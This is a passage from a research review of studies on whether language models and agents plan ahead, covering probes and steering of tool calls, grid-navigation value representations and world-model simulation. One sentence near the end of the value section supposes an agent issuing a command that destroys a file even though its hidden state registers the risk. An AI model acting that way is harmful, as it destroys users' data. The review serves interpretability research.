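The researchers then examined 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve, classifying 13 as planned and 11 as improvised and leaving the rest without a clear label. In one planned case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. Python counts from zero, so the solution contains `x[1]`. A feature for the "1" was active several tokens earlier, when the model was predicting the comma before the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The missing comma is more informative than any effect on the "1" itself, because suppressing a feature for "1" would make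 "1" less likely later anyway.

In another exercise, the task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, for which there is a formula:

n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6.

The model represented the "2" in the last factor before it wrote the opening bracket. Without that feature, it did not use the formula and instead wrote a recursive function that gave wrong answers.

Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when the model plans. It switched between planning and improvising on similar exercises, and even between successive tokens. Its plans could also be bad. The base version of the model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In the exercise on tetrahedral numbers, it prepared for both the correct "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign led it to the right answer. Instruction tuning seems to have helped the model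 choose between plans it could already form.

These plans are all for tokens in a program. When the model plans the "1" in the sorting exercise, it might represent the sorted list in some form, or it might just be planning the character that usually appears in such code, and either would pass the test.

### Chains of thought

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens. If a model planned its whole argument at the start, its early hidden states should contain the answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to look for the answer in those states on 12 kinds of task. They used the open model Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning.

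In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list, and it counted through the list in its chain of thought. With the specially trained model, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about chance, after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last. In a task about whether two points on a graph are connected, the answer likewise became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

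The answer to a general-knowledge question was sometimes readable almost immediately, but this early signal was less accurate than the answer the same model gave when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan worked out in advance.

They also used a probe to test how well a hidden state predicts the tokens that follow it. The correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy declined after that. It declined later in tasks like counting digits, where the written reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Attempts to predict the total length of the reasoning mostly failed. Where they succeeded, as with counting, the model could have used the length of the list in the question.

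This is good evidence that models don't know the results of long calculations before they write them out, but weaker evidence that they lack plans. Both models were close to chance on the counting task when they had to answer directly, so there was no answer for the probe to find. Someone adding up a long column of figures doesn't know the total in advance, but she does know that she will add up the column and report the total. A model could likewise represent a procedure without representing its result, and a probe for the answer would miss the plan.

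### How strong, how far and how general

The evidence for lookahead is strong over short distances. In the experiments on articles, rhymes and code, changing a representation changed the later text, and this held across several models and methods. The evidence is much weaker over long distances, since no experiment covered here found a causal plan for specific words that extended beyond a line of verse or a short program.

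In ordinary prose, models may usually plan only a few tokens ahead. Ma and Rui ran their probes on general text as a control, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing common words. Rhyme words about as far away were much easier to predict, so the range depends on the kind of text. Similarly, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the model's internal computation carried information mainly about the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but carried a good deal about distant tokens in a path-finding task.

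Some apparent foresight also comes from text the model has already written. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models generate series of random samples. Hidden states predicted nearby tokens much better than distant ones, but the predictions improved greatly as the context filled with the model's own output. A model may therefore start with a vague plan and commit to it by reading what it has written. This could matter for agents because they sometimes write very little of their own context.

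Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning abilities they found as piecemeal rather than general. The circuit that picks "an" is different from the one that finds a rhyme, and a model can have one without the other. They suspect that models learn to plan only where it noticeably reduces their training error, and that pretraining offers little such benefit. If a model in pretraining predicts "a" where the text has "an", its next prediction still starts from the correct word. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan. This is still a conjecture, and Xu and colleagues' specially trained model still didn't compute its answers early. However, that model could reason in writing, so it may have had little need to plan silently.

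The models tested are all smaller or older than the strongest ones in use now. Planning generally increased with size within a model family, so current models probably plan further ahead. On this evidence, the ability that could carry over to an agent is preparing for particular words within a short stretch of its own writing, most reliably where the format is strict. A shell command is short and strictly formatted, so a model could well be preparing for the file name before it writes `mv`. A plan that spans several commands would have to last much longer and persist through results that the model didn't write.

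## Planning ahead when the continuation is a tool call

Planning could carry over from text to tool calls in several ways. A model might prepare the later arguments of a call while it writes the earlier ones. It might decide, before it writes anything, whether to make a call. It might keep a plan for several calls while the harness adds results to the context. A model could have any one of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

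Preparing arguments is the closest parallel to choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming. The agent that renamed a file first wrote the command `mv draft.txt report.txt`, then the argument `workdir`, which sets the folder the command runs in. The command gives the file names without a path, so it works only in the folder that holds the files. The model may have already represented that folder when it wrote the names, or it may have picked a folder to suit them afterwards.

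When Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to end a line of a poem on "rabbit", it wrote every word between the plan and the rhyme, so it could choose words that led there. An agent's next command may come after a page of shell output that it didn't choose and that could make its plan impossible. The agent therefore has to keep its plan through irrelevant results but abandon it when a result shows that the plan won't work.

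### Deciding to call a tool

In some models a tool call begins with a special marker, so the first token shows whether the model is making a call. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, used this to study the open model Qwen3-8B. They built pairs of prompts with the same coding task, instructions and tool description but a different verb. They kept only the pairs in which the model called the tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in prose when asked to "discuss" it.

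They then copied the hidden state at the end of each "write" prompt into the run on its "discuss" partner. At layer 24, this made the model start a call on all of the 200 pairs they had held out for testing. To get a single direction for the decision, they averaged the difference between the two states over 300 other pairs:

μ = mean of (h_write − h_discuss).

Adding μ to the hidden state raised the share of "discuss" prompts that led to a call from 0 to 100 percent, and subtracting it from "write" prompts did the reverse. This is evidence that the model uses this direction in deciding whether to make a call. After rescaling, the same direction also controlled the decision outside coding, in every test case involving web search, database queries and email. In the middle of long customer-support tasks with many tools, subtracting μ prevented 36.7 percent of calls, and adding it produced calls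 on 70 percent of turns that would have been text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5 percent of decisions. Six other models had a similar direction, though in Granite-3.3-8B it worked in only 43 percent of cases in the new domains.

The direction seems to reflect suppression of the call more than a decision to make one. The model's average probability of starting a call was 0.85 with a neutral request and 0.004 with a request for analysis. Instructions on how to format a call were enough to push the probability close to 1 for both kinds of request. Gong and colleagues found features that respond to analysis requests and suppress the call, and removing the five strongest made the model call the tool on 25.5 percent of those prompts. A model in a harness may therefore call tools by default unless something in the request suppresses the call.

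None of this meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, because the vector controls the next token and forward planning has to reach at least two tokens ahead. Gong and colleagues also didn't check whether the calls had sensible arguments. The decision to call may also be partly specific to the harness. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) likewise found a shared direction for whether to call, but with additional structure specific to each tool and harness.

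Models that reason in writing before they act have a longer gap between deciding on a tool call and making it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict, before the first token of reasoning, whether the model would call a tool. The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random case where the model calls a tool above a random case where it doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at its end more than 80 percent of the time, although accuracy dipped in between.

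The researchers also tried to flip the decision by steering the model with a vector like μ. At the highest strength they used, this worked in 11 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction of the change. An unrelated vector flipped no decisions. In one case, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. The unmodified model explained that it couldn't play music. The steered model's reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

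Here the same intervention changes both the call and the words that lead up to it, which looks like backward planning. The steering results show that this direction influences calls. But because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model was reasoning, the results don't show that the state before the reasoning was enough to cause a call many tokens later.

### Information that a model may not use

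A model can also represent facts relevant to a call without acting on them. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models attempt tasks without tools, and counted a tool as necessary when the model failed. Probes of the model's hidden state before it wrote anything could predict whether it needed a tool, with AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96.

The models' behaviour was much less discriminating. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks that models could mostly solve without a tool. When the researchers prompted the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent, because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. The probe still scored 0.93 on this model.

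These probes show only that the information is present. They are also trained to predict whether the model will fail a task, so they may detect difficulty rather than anything about tools. Sun and colleagues used the probe's output to choose a sentence about whether a tool was necessary, which they placed at the start of the model's reply. This cut tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by only 1.7 percent. But the probe's output influences the call through the inserted text, so the method doesn't show that the model uses the information on its own.

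*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains separate probes to predict whether a tool is needed and whether the model calls one. The paper also reports that steering can change whether the model calls a tool, which provides causal evidence about the action in addition to the probes' predictions.

Researchers have also used probes to identify what kind of help a request calls for. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) classified requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation or other processing, and whether they change the state of an external system. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, probes predicted all three classifications correctly for 92.5 to 94.8 percent of 920 test requests. The models did substantially worse when asked to classify the same requests in words.

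For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for changing an external system was right 99.2 percent of the time. The labels follow the explicit verbs in the request, so "Find a hotel" counts as observing even if the user means to book one. The probe therefore detects a property of the request rather than the effect the model is about to have. Choo and colleagues show that this information is present, but leave open whether it influences any tool call.

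### Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, come closest to testing whether a model plans the contents of a call. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the hidden states from a few requests that needed it. To steer a model from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two tools' averages before the model wrote the tool's name. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 percent of pairs. Without steering, the models chose that tool at most 1 percent of the time.

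This steering acted on the network's last layer, where it can change only the next token. With four tools whose names all begin with "get", steering a weather request toward `get_news` only promoted "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model went on to write `get_weather`. Steering also worked in earlier layers, where removing the part of the direction that simply raises the scores of tool names left at least 92 percent of the tool switches intact in the three models tested. So the choice of tool has causal effects before the output layer, but the model writes the tool's name immediately afterwards, which again is too soon to count as forward planning.

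After steering, the arguments often changed to fit the new tool. A request for Apple's stock price normally produced a call with the ticker `AAPL`, but steering toward the search tool produced the query `Apple stock price`. The arguments adapted in a similar way when the researchers supplied the new tool's name without any steering. The model can fit the arguments to a tool name that is already written, so the change after steering does not show that it had planned the whole call.

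Wu, Wang and colleagues also tried and failed to control the value of an argument directly. Their failure doesn't rule out planning, since they may have intervened in the wrong place or the wrong way. Tool-call arguments are often code, and the best current reason to expect models to plan them comes from code written as text. Nainani and colleagues found that a small model prepared the `1` in `x[1]` before writing the comma that led to it.

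### Keeping a plan across results

A plan for several tool calls has to include how they depend on each other, such as a later call using a customer ID that an earlier one looked up. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, looked for such links in the residual stream of Qwen3-32B while it handled customer requests for a simulated shop. They counted two calls as linked if a string from the first call's result reappeared in the second call's arguments. A probe detected links with AUROC 0.87, compared with 0.79 for a classifier given only the order of the calls.

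The probe received hidden states from both calls. It may therefore detect where a value came from, which the model can look up in its context at the later call, rather than a plan made at the earlier one. Sun and Kazakov tested for influence by patching the hidden state at the earlier call. The patch slightly shifted the probe's readout at the later call, so the information does travel forward through the network. But the agent's next call didn't change in any of 80 pairs of runs. This is again evidence that the links are present in the hidden states, with no sign that they control what the agent does.

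Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how long a plan makes a difference. They ran Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and early in each task asked it to list its remaining steps. The plan stayed in the context. They then replayed the same actions and results with the request and the plan cut out, and compared the hidden states just before each action:

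contrast = 1 − cos(h_with plan, h_without plan).

The contrast is zero when the two states point in the same direction. Averaged over 80 tasks, it fell about fourfold, from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

Cutting out the plan is an intervention, so the contrast measures a causal effect on the agent's hidden states, not on its actions. A fall in the contrast doesn't mean the agent forgot the plan. The replayed history keeps the agent's comments from each turn, and from the first action onwards these can repeat parts of the plan. Both versions then contain some of the plan, which makes their hidden states more alike. The two versions also differ in length and in the position of every token after the plan, and Mehta and Datta could not separate these influences from the content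 of the plan. In a small exploratory test on Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before each action, the contrast grew over time to about 0.13.

Their attempts to affect behaviour through the plan had little success. Adding the measured direction to Llama's hidden states left the success rate about the same. In a separate test, agents succeeded in 56.7 percent of runs with their full history and in 22 percent when the harness kept only the system instructions and the four latest messages. When the harness also kept the plan, they succeeded in 20.7 percent. The agents apparently needed other parts of the history, such as earlier observations, more than the plan.

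All of this concerns a plan that the agent wrote down and could reread before every action. A latent plan leaves no record except in the words it has already influenced. To shape a later call, it would have to remain usable in the hidden states of earlier tokens, or the model would have to work it out again from the context. Working it out again might be adequate for an agent, and would take the latest results into account, but the original plan would not have persisted.

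### Moving "an accountant" into a tool call

Searches of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that locates a lookahead circuit on ordinary text and then tests it on tool calls. The direction that Gong and colleagues found transfers from one kind of tool call to another, not from text to tool calls as far as their reported result shows. It is therefore still unknown whether models reuse the planning they learned on text for tool calls.

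The experiment would be fairly simple to run with existing methods. Suppose a tool called `save` takes a file mode and then the content to write. Its description requires mode `wb` for a word that begins with a vowel and `w` for any other word. This rule is arbitrary, but it makes the mode depend on the coming word almost as "a" and "an" do. Because `w` is very common in ordinary code, it could serve as the default that the model has to override.

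A researcher would first find the "accountant" features on the original sentence about someone who handles financial records. She would then ask the model to save that person's job title, and intervene on the same features just before it writes the mode. The features have to affect the mode, so finding them active there wouldn't be enough. Hanna and Ameisen note that their planning features seem to represent the word in general, so they could be active whenever accountants are relevant.

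She would also need a version of the tool that takes the content before the mode. A model that chooses the right mode only when the content comes first can apply the rule but fails to look ahead.

| Result with the mode first | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Zeroing the "accountant" features makes `wb` less likely, and replacing them with features for "pilot" produces `w` and then `pilot` | The call reuses planning features from text |
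| The mode is right and the features from text don't affect it, but other features found on tool calls do | Separate machinery |
| Replacing the features changes the content but not the mode | Forward planning without backward planning |
| The model nearly always writes `w`, but gets the mode right when the content comes first | No planning of the mode |

When writing a tool call, the model could reuse only part of its machinery for planning text, because the features that promote "an" don't help it write `wb`. Showing that the model uses separate machinery would also be harder than showing reuse, since an intervention on the features from text could fail simply because the model holds a second copy of the word.

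The same design could test whether a plan lasts after a tool returns a result. The researcher could split the tool into `open`, which takes the mode and returns a number for the file, and `write`, which takes that number and the content. She would let the model save any job title, since otherwise it could work out "accountant" again from the request. She would then boost the "accountant" features only before the call to `open` and keep the altered hidden states in memory. If the plan lasts, the model should write `accountant` more often in the second call. The mode alone can't explain such an increase, because `wb` fits "architect" just as well. She could also have `open` return an error saying that `wb` is unavailable. A model with a useful plan would drop "accountant" and save a title that fits the other mode.

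## What agents represent about states and results

A model that prepares the word "accountant" before it writes `wb` is planning a string. To plan toward an effect, it has to represent the current state of its environment and the result of each available action, and choose by comparing those results. Researchers have looked for these abilities mostly in agents that move around small grids, where they can calculate the best move exactly and compare it with what the agent represents and does.

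### Action value

Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of how good an action is. The return, R, is the total reward that an agent goes on to collect. The action value of a in state s is the return to expect if the agent takes a now and follows its policy π afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[R | state s, action a, then π].

Suppose an agent is at [1,1] on a five-by-five grid, where the first number is the column from the left and the second is the row from the bottom, both counted from zero. The goal is at [1,4], three cells straight up. Obstacles at [1,3], [0,2] and [2,2] make the cell above the agent a dead end. If each later move subtracts one point and the agent takes the shortest route from wherever it lands, the value of a move is minus the number of moves remaining after it.

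| Move | New cell | Distance to goal, ignoring obstacles | Moves still to go | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | [1,2] | 2 | 8 | −8 |
| Right | [2,1] | 4 | 6 | **−6** |
| Left | [0,1] | 4 | 8 | −8 |
| Down | [1,0] | 4 | 8 | −8 |

Going up brings the agent closest to the goal but leads into a dead end, so going right has the highest value. An agent that compares action values takes this detour, while one that heads straight for the goal goes up into the dead end.

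These values depend on what the agent does after its first move. If it would wander back and forth whichever move it made, all four moves are about equally bad.

### Maps and upcoming moves

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed study of what an agent represents about its surroundings, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B a complete grid as text, with one token per cell, and asked for one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 cells on a side and ranged from open floor to mazes.

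The model chose a best move 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest. Obstacles had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 100 percent on open floor to 66.6 percent in mazes. Accuracy also fell roughly linearly with the agent's distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model's success doesn't seem to depend on familiar layouts.

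Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to classify each cell of the grid from the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt. A small neural network probe classified about 70 percent of cells correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal less than two cells from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but showed walls poorly.

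Another probe was meant to read the agent's plan. It predicted the next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't build a route by extending its own guesses. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best version of the probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four directions. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3 percent of cases. Random guessing would do so in about 0.1 percent, but that rate is easy to beat without knowing the plan, because an agent often repeats its last move.

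The hidden states contain a rough map and some information about the next few moves, but neither shows that the model compares moves by their results.

### The value-policy gap

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for action values directly. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on two tasks.

The first task used 1,400 maps of five by five cells. The agent could see only the four cells next to it, but the harness listed all the free and blocked cells the agent had seen in every prompt. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal within 24 steps on 12.6 percent of maps, GPT-OSS-20B on 54.6 percent and the larger Qwen model on 58.1 percent. Failed agents often went in circles. The smaller Qwen model alternated between the same two actions at some point in 81.2 percent of its runs.

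A linear probe on the models' hidden states nevertheless correctly recovered the status of all 25 cells of the map in 72 to 80 percent of cases. This is weak evidence that the hidden states contain more than a copy of the prompt, since the prompt lists those cells and the probe may be reading a copy of that list.

The distances to the goal are a better test because the prompt doesn't contain them. Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move as

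V(s, a) = −d(cell reached by a, goal),

where d is the length of the shortest route on the map seen so far, with unseen cells counted as free. The better move is therefore one that the agent could have worked out from its prompt. They trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. As a baseline they used Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal ignoring obstacles. The probe still ranked moves correctly where a known obstacle forced a detour and Manhattan distance gave the wrong order.

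The second task was WebShop, a simulated online store in which an agent searches for a product that fits an instruction and buys it. The reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how well the purchase fits. No formula gives the value of clicking on a product, so the researchers estimated it by making the agent click, letting the model continue from there 40 times, and averaging the rewards. They then used a probe to predict which of two products had the higher value from the hidden states at the products' identifiers in the prompt. It was right about 80 percent of the time. Ranking products by how closely their wording matches the instruction is already a strong baseline on this task.

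The table compares the probe's choices with the models' own in the same states. The remaining cases are those where both were wrong.

| Task | Model | Both pick the better action | Only the probe does | Only the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | **58.3%** | 1.8% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | **37.5%** | 0.1% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | **34.2%** | 0.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | **43.9%** | 8.3% |
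| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | **39.8%** | 12.7% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | **39.8%** | 9.5% |

Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation. In the grid, the probe is right in at least 97.9 percent of states, so the gap almost equals the model's error rate. Nearly every time the model makes a bad move, a probe can find the better one in the model's hidden state.

The WebShop figures cover only choices the model was unsure about. The researchers kept only states where the model, when sampled repeatedly, clicked on at least two different products, and compared products it had chosen. The model got roughly half of these choices right, but its error rate over all shopping decisions could well be lower.

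A similar gap appears in games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B play repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose between the actions with fixed but hidden probabilities. The researchers estimated those probabilities with a probe on the model's activations and calculated the action with the highest expected payoff. Choosing actions this way beat the model's own play in about 95 percent of games.

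Part of that result may have a simpler explanation. The opponent's probabilities are close to a count of its past actions, which the prompt lists. When Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw history instead of the hidden states, it did almost as well. In these games, the models may just be failing to use information in their prompts, without having computed much from it. But the raw-history predictor was near chance for harder quantities, such as the game's equilibrium strategies, so the models do compute some things that aren't easy to read off the prompt. Luo and colleagues compared their probes with rules of thumb, which is a weaker control than a predictor trained on the raw map.

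Stronger models may have a smaller gap. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap for GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model, largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

### Pushing the model toward the better action

If a model chose its actions using the direction that the probe reads, pushing its hidden state along that direction should change its choices. Luo and colleagues found that the push had little effect when they scaled it to the change in value they wanted. A larger push worked in some layers, but with no consistent pattern across the two tasks.

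They also tried an alternative, which they call Natural Value Transport. For the grid, they took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was blocked in one and free in the other. They recorded the change in the decoded values, Δv, and the change in the hidden state, Δh, and fitted a matrix B so that over many pairs

Δh ≈ B Δv.

To make the model favour a move, they chose a change in values, δv, that favoured that move and added B δv to the hidden state. For WebShop, they fitted B to the differences between two products in the same prompt.

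The earlier toy network, in which the next layer reads a but not b, shows why this can work when the probe's direction fails. If both numbers rose with the value of going right, pushing along the direction of a probe trained on b would not change the choice. But a real change in value moves both a and b, so B learns to move both, which changes the choice.

The learned edits shifted the models' preferences toward the higher-valued action more consistently, mainly in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not reproduce this pattern, nor did edits made by shuffling B or the data used to fit it. The researchers then used a probe to pick the better action at each step and B to push the model toward it. On 100 test maps, success rose from 14 to 30 percent for the smaller Qwen model, from 58 to 64 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 percent for the larger Qwen model. Average WebShop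 rewards rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

This shows that the researchers could make value information useful, but not that the models normally choose by value. The paired prompts differ both in whether a cell is blocked and in the value of moving toward it, so the edit may carry information about the map. In late layers, the edit may also directly make the text of the favoured move more likely. In the grid, the software replaced any move into a known obstacle with the probe's best legal move, which may explain some of the improvement.

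Other attempts to change an agent's choice through its hidden states have had mixed results. In the games with two actions, Sobotka and colleagues steered along their probe's direction and moved the models' play closer to the intended target in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Arghal and colleagues copied hidden states between runs with different grids, one layer at a time, and changed none of 456 actions. Copying all layers together always worked, but doing so at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different prompt. As with rhymes, a failed patch is hard to interpret when the model can recover the same information from another layer or token.

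### What written reasoning changes

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before each move. Arghal and colleagues found that the map decoded from its hidden states was 75 percent accurate before the reasoning and 60 percent accurate after it, while accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. The hidden states after reasoning were better for predicting up to four moves, and those before it were better for five or more. Just before the model answers, its hidden state seems to hold less about the surroundings and more about the immediate action.

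The model may still represent the map, because it can draw on the hidden states of the printed grid and the probe covered only the last few tokens. The 66.5 percent score also partly reflects the probe's limits, since the model has practically settled on its move by that point and a perfect readout would score close to 100 percent.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used a grid where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. They measured how well each move fits the state decoded from the model. If q is the probe's distribution over possible states and g(s, a) is the value of the state that a leads to from s, the belief-action gap is

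R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)], with s drawn from q.

The gap is zero when no other move has a higher expected value. The researchers estimated g from the agent's own choices, so the gap measures how well a move fits the agent's apparent preferences. After reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probe's accuracy at locating the agent's exact cell also fell, from 34.8 to 13.1 percent. Both gap figures depend on a rough estimate of g, which predicted only 29.2 percent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after.

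In a separate test, Okcu and colleagues trained the same value model on the same hidden states with different labels. It predicted the best moves with 96.0 percent accuracy and the agent's own moves with 45.4 percent. Random sampling makes an agent's moves harder to predict, but the difference is large enough to suggest the same kind of gap Luo and colleagues found.

They then interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose immediately. Its preferred move typically changed several times, then settled about halfway through. To test how much the reasoning text mattered, they combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model gave an average probability of 60 to 67 percent to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and only 13 to 17 percent to its original move on the grid.

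When the researchers added a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases where that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed 9.6 percent of choices. Steering the hidden states just before the answer produced the intended move 3.6 percent of the time, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Okcu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the information in those states is unused. But if the model compares its options mainly by writing about them, probes at the end of the prompt will miss much of the comparison.

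### Do decoded values amount to plans over effects?

Moves in these experiments change the state of a simulator outside the model, but each prompt includes nearly everything relevant about that state. The agent never has to keep track of a change it isn't shown, as it would after `mv` renames a file without printing anything. A model could therefore do well in these experiments and still lose track of the files on a real disk.

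The researchers also chose how to define the values. In the grid, they calculated them as if the agent would take the shortest route after its next move. This assumption is false for the smaller Qwen model, which reaches the goal one time in eight, so the "better" move may often have made no difference to whether it arrived. The WebShop values avoid this problem because they come from the model's own continuations. The gap appears there too, though with the selected states and a less accurate probe.

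A model that only predicts text could also use action values, because working out the shortest route helps predict the next line in a record of somebody navigating well. A decoded value is therefore consistent with both a model that plans to reach the goal and one that computes distances only to predict the move such a record would contain. None of these studies ran the swap test on the controls, for example by making UP move the agent down and checking whether the decoded values and the choices both change to match.

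Some of the models' choices seem to depend more on words than on results. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door from a grid but left the key, GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. They suspect the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, since keys usually mean progress in games. Sobotka and colleagues found that models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled "A" but a much lower one when it was labeled "B". The models still favored "A" when the researchers rearranged the labels, although the letter doesn't affect the payoff.

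Despite these problems, the grid results make it hard to believe that such models represent only the words they are about to write. The hidden states contain distances that account for obstacles. The prompt doesn't state these distances, and a simple rule about direction can't reproduce them. The studies also show that an agent can act badly even when it has the information it needs to act well. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model chose to move in a blocked direction but, when asked separately, correctly said that the direction was blocked.

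If a probe on a working agent detects that a shell command would destroy a file, and the agent issues the command anyway, a developer still can't tell whether the agent was trying to destroy the file.

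## Two other routes to planning toward effects

An agent could plan toward effects even if none of the mechanisms that prepare the word "accountant" carry over to tool calls. It can plan in writing, by predicting what each possible action would do and picking the one with the best predicted result. Training can also make a model favour actions that turn out well, whether or not the model predicts their results.

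### Writing out the future before acting

Suppose an agent has to rename `draft.txt` to `report.txt`, but the folder already contains another `report.txt`. The harness samples several candidates from the model instead of taking its first command. The model generates a plain `mv draft.txt report.txt`, the same command with an option that refuses to overwrite files, and a pair of commands that moves the old report to `report-old.txt` before renaming the draft.

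The harness then prompts the model to predict what each candidate would do. The model writes that the first would silently destroy the old report, the second would change nothing, and the third would keep both files. Finally, the harness shows the model the candidates with their predicted results, prompts it to choose one, and executes only that one.

A world model predicts the results of actions, and a text-based world model describes those results in words. The agent can serve as its own world model or consult a separate one. Each step in the procedure is ordinary text generation, but the final command depends on a comparison of predicted effects. If the tool description stated that `mv` deletes files, the predictions should change, and so should the choice of command. The whole system could therefore pass the swap test even if the model inside it had no latent plans.

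An early version for websites appeared in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). It did better on three benchmarks than agents that act without simulating, and it was four to five times more efficient than tree search. Tree search takes real actions and then backtracks, but live websites often don't allow backtracking.

In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure in the simulated store WebShop with five candidates per step. The success rate rose from 19 to 26 percent for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and from 14.5 to 24 percent for Qwen3-8B. The method needs K + 2 model calls per step for K candidates, so seven here.

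*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent look further ahead. The agent first decides how many steps to imagine, from zero up to a limit. It proposes an action, a world model predicts the resulting state, and the process repeats from each predicted state for the chosen number of steps. The agent then checks the imagined sequence for conflicts and dead ends and picks a real action, which may differ from the first imagined one.

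In the household game ALFWorld, this raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 19.3 to 41.4 percent without further training of the agent. Success rose from 25.7 to 82.9 percent on the simplest fetching tasks but stayed at 12.5 percent on tasks that involve heating an object. The world model had also been trained on recordings of ALFWorld, including expert play. When the researchers replaced it with DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without that training, the agent did noticeably worse. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the world model's training on the game rather than from looking ahead.

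### How accurate the predictions are

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models predict an environment's next response word for word. They compared prompted commercial models with small open models they had fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded interactions.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
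|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online store) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |

The low scores in TextWorld are partly an artefact, because different wordings can describe the same state. The difficulty in WebShop is real, because a model has to know what the store sells to predict a page of search results.

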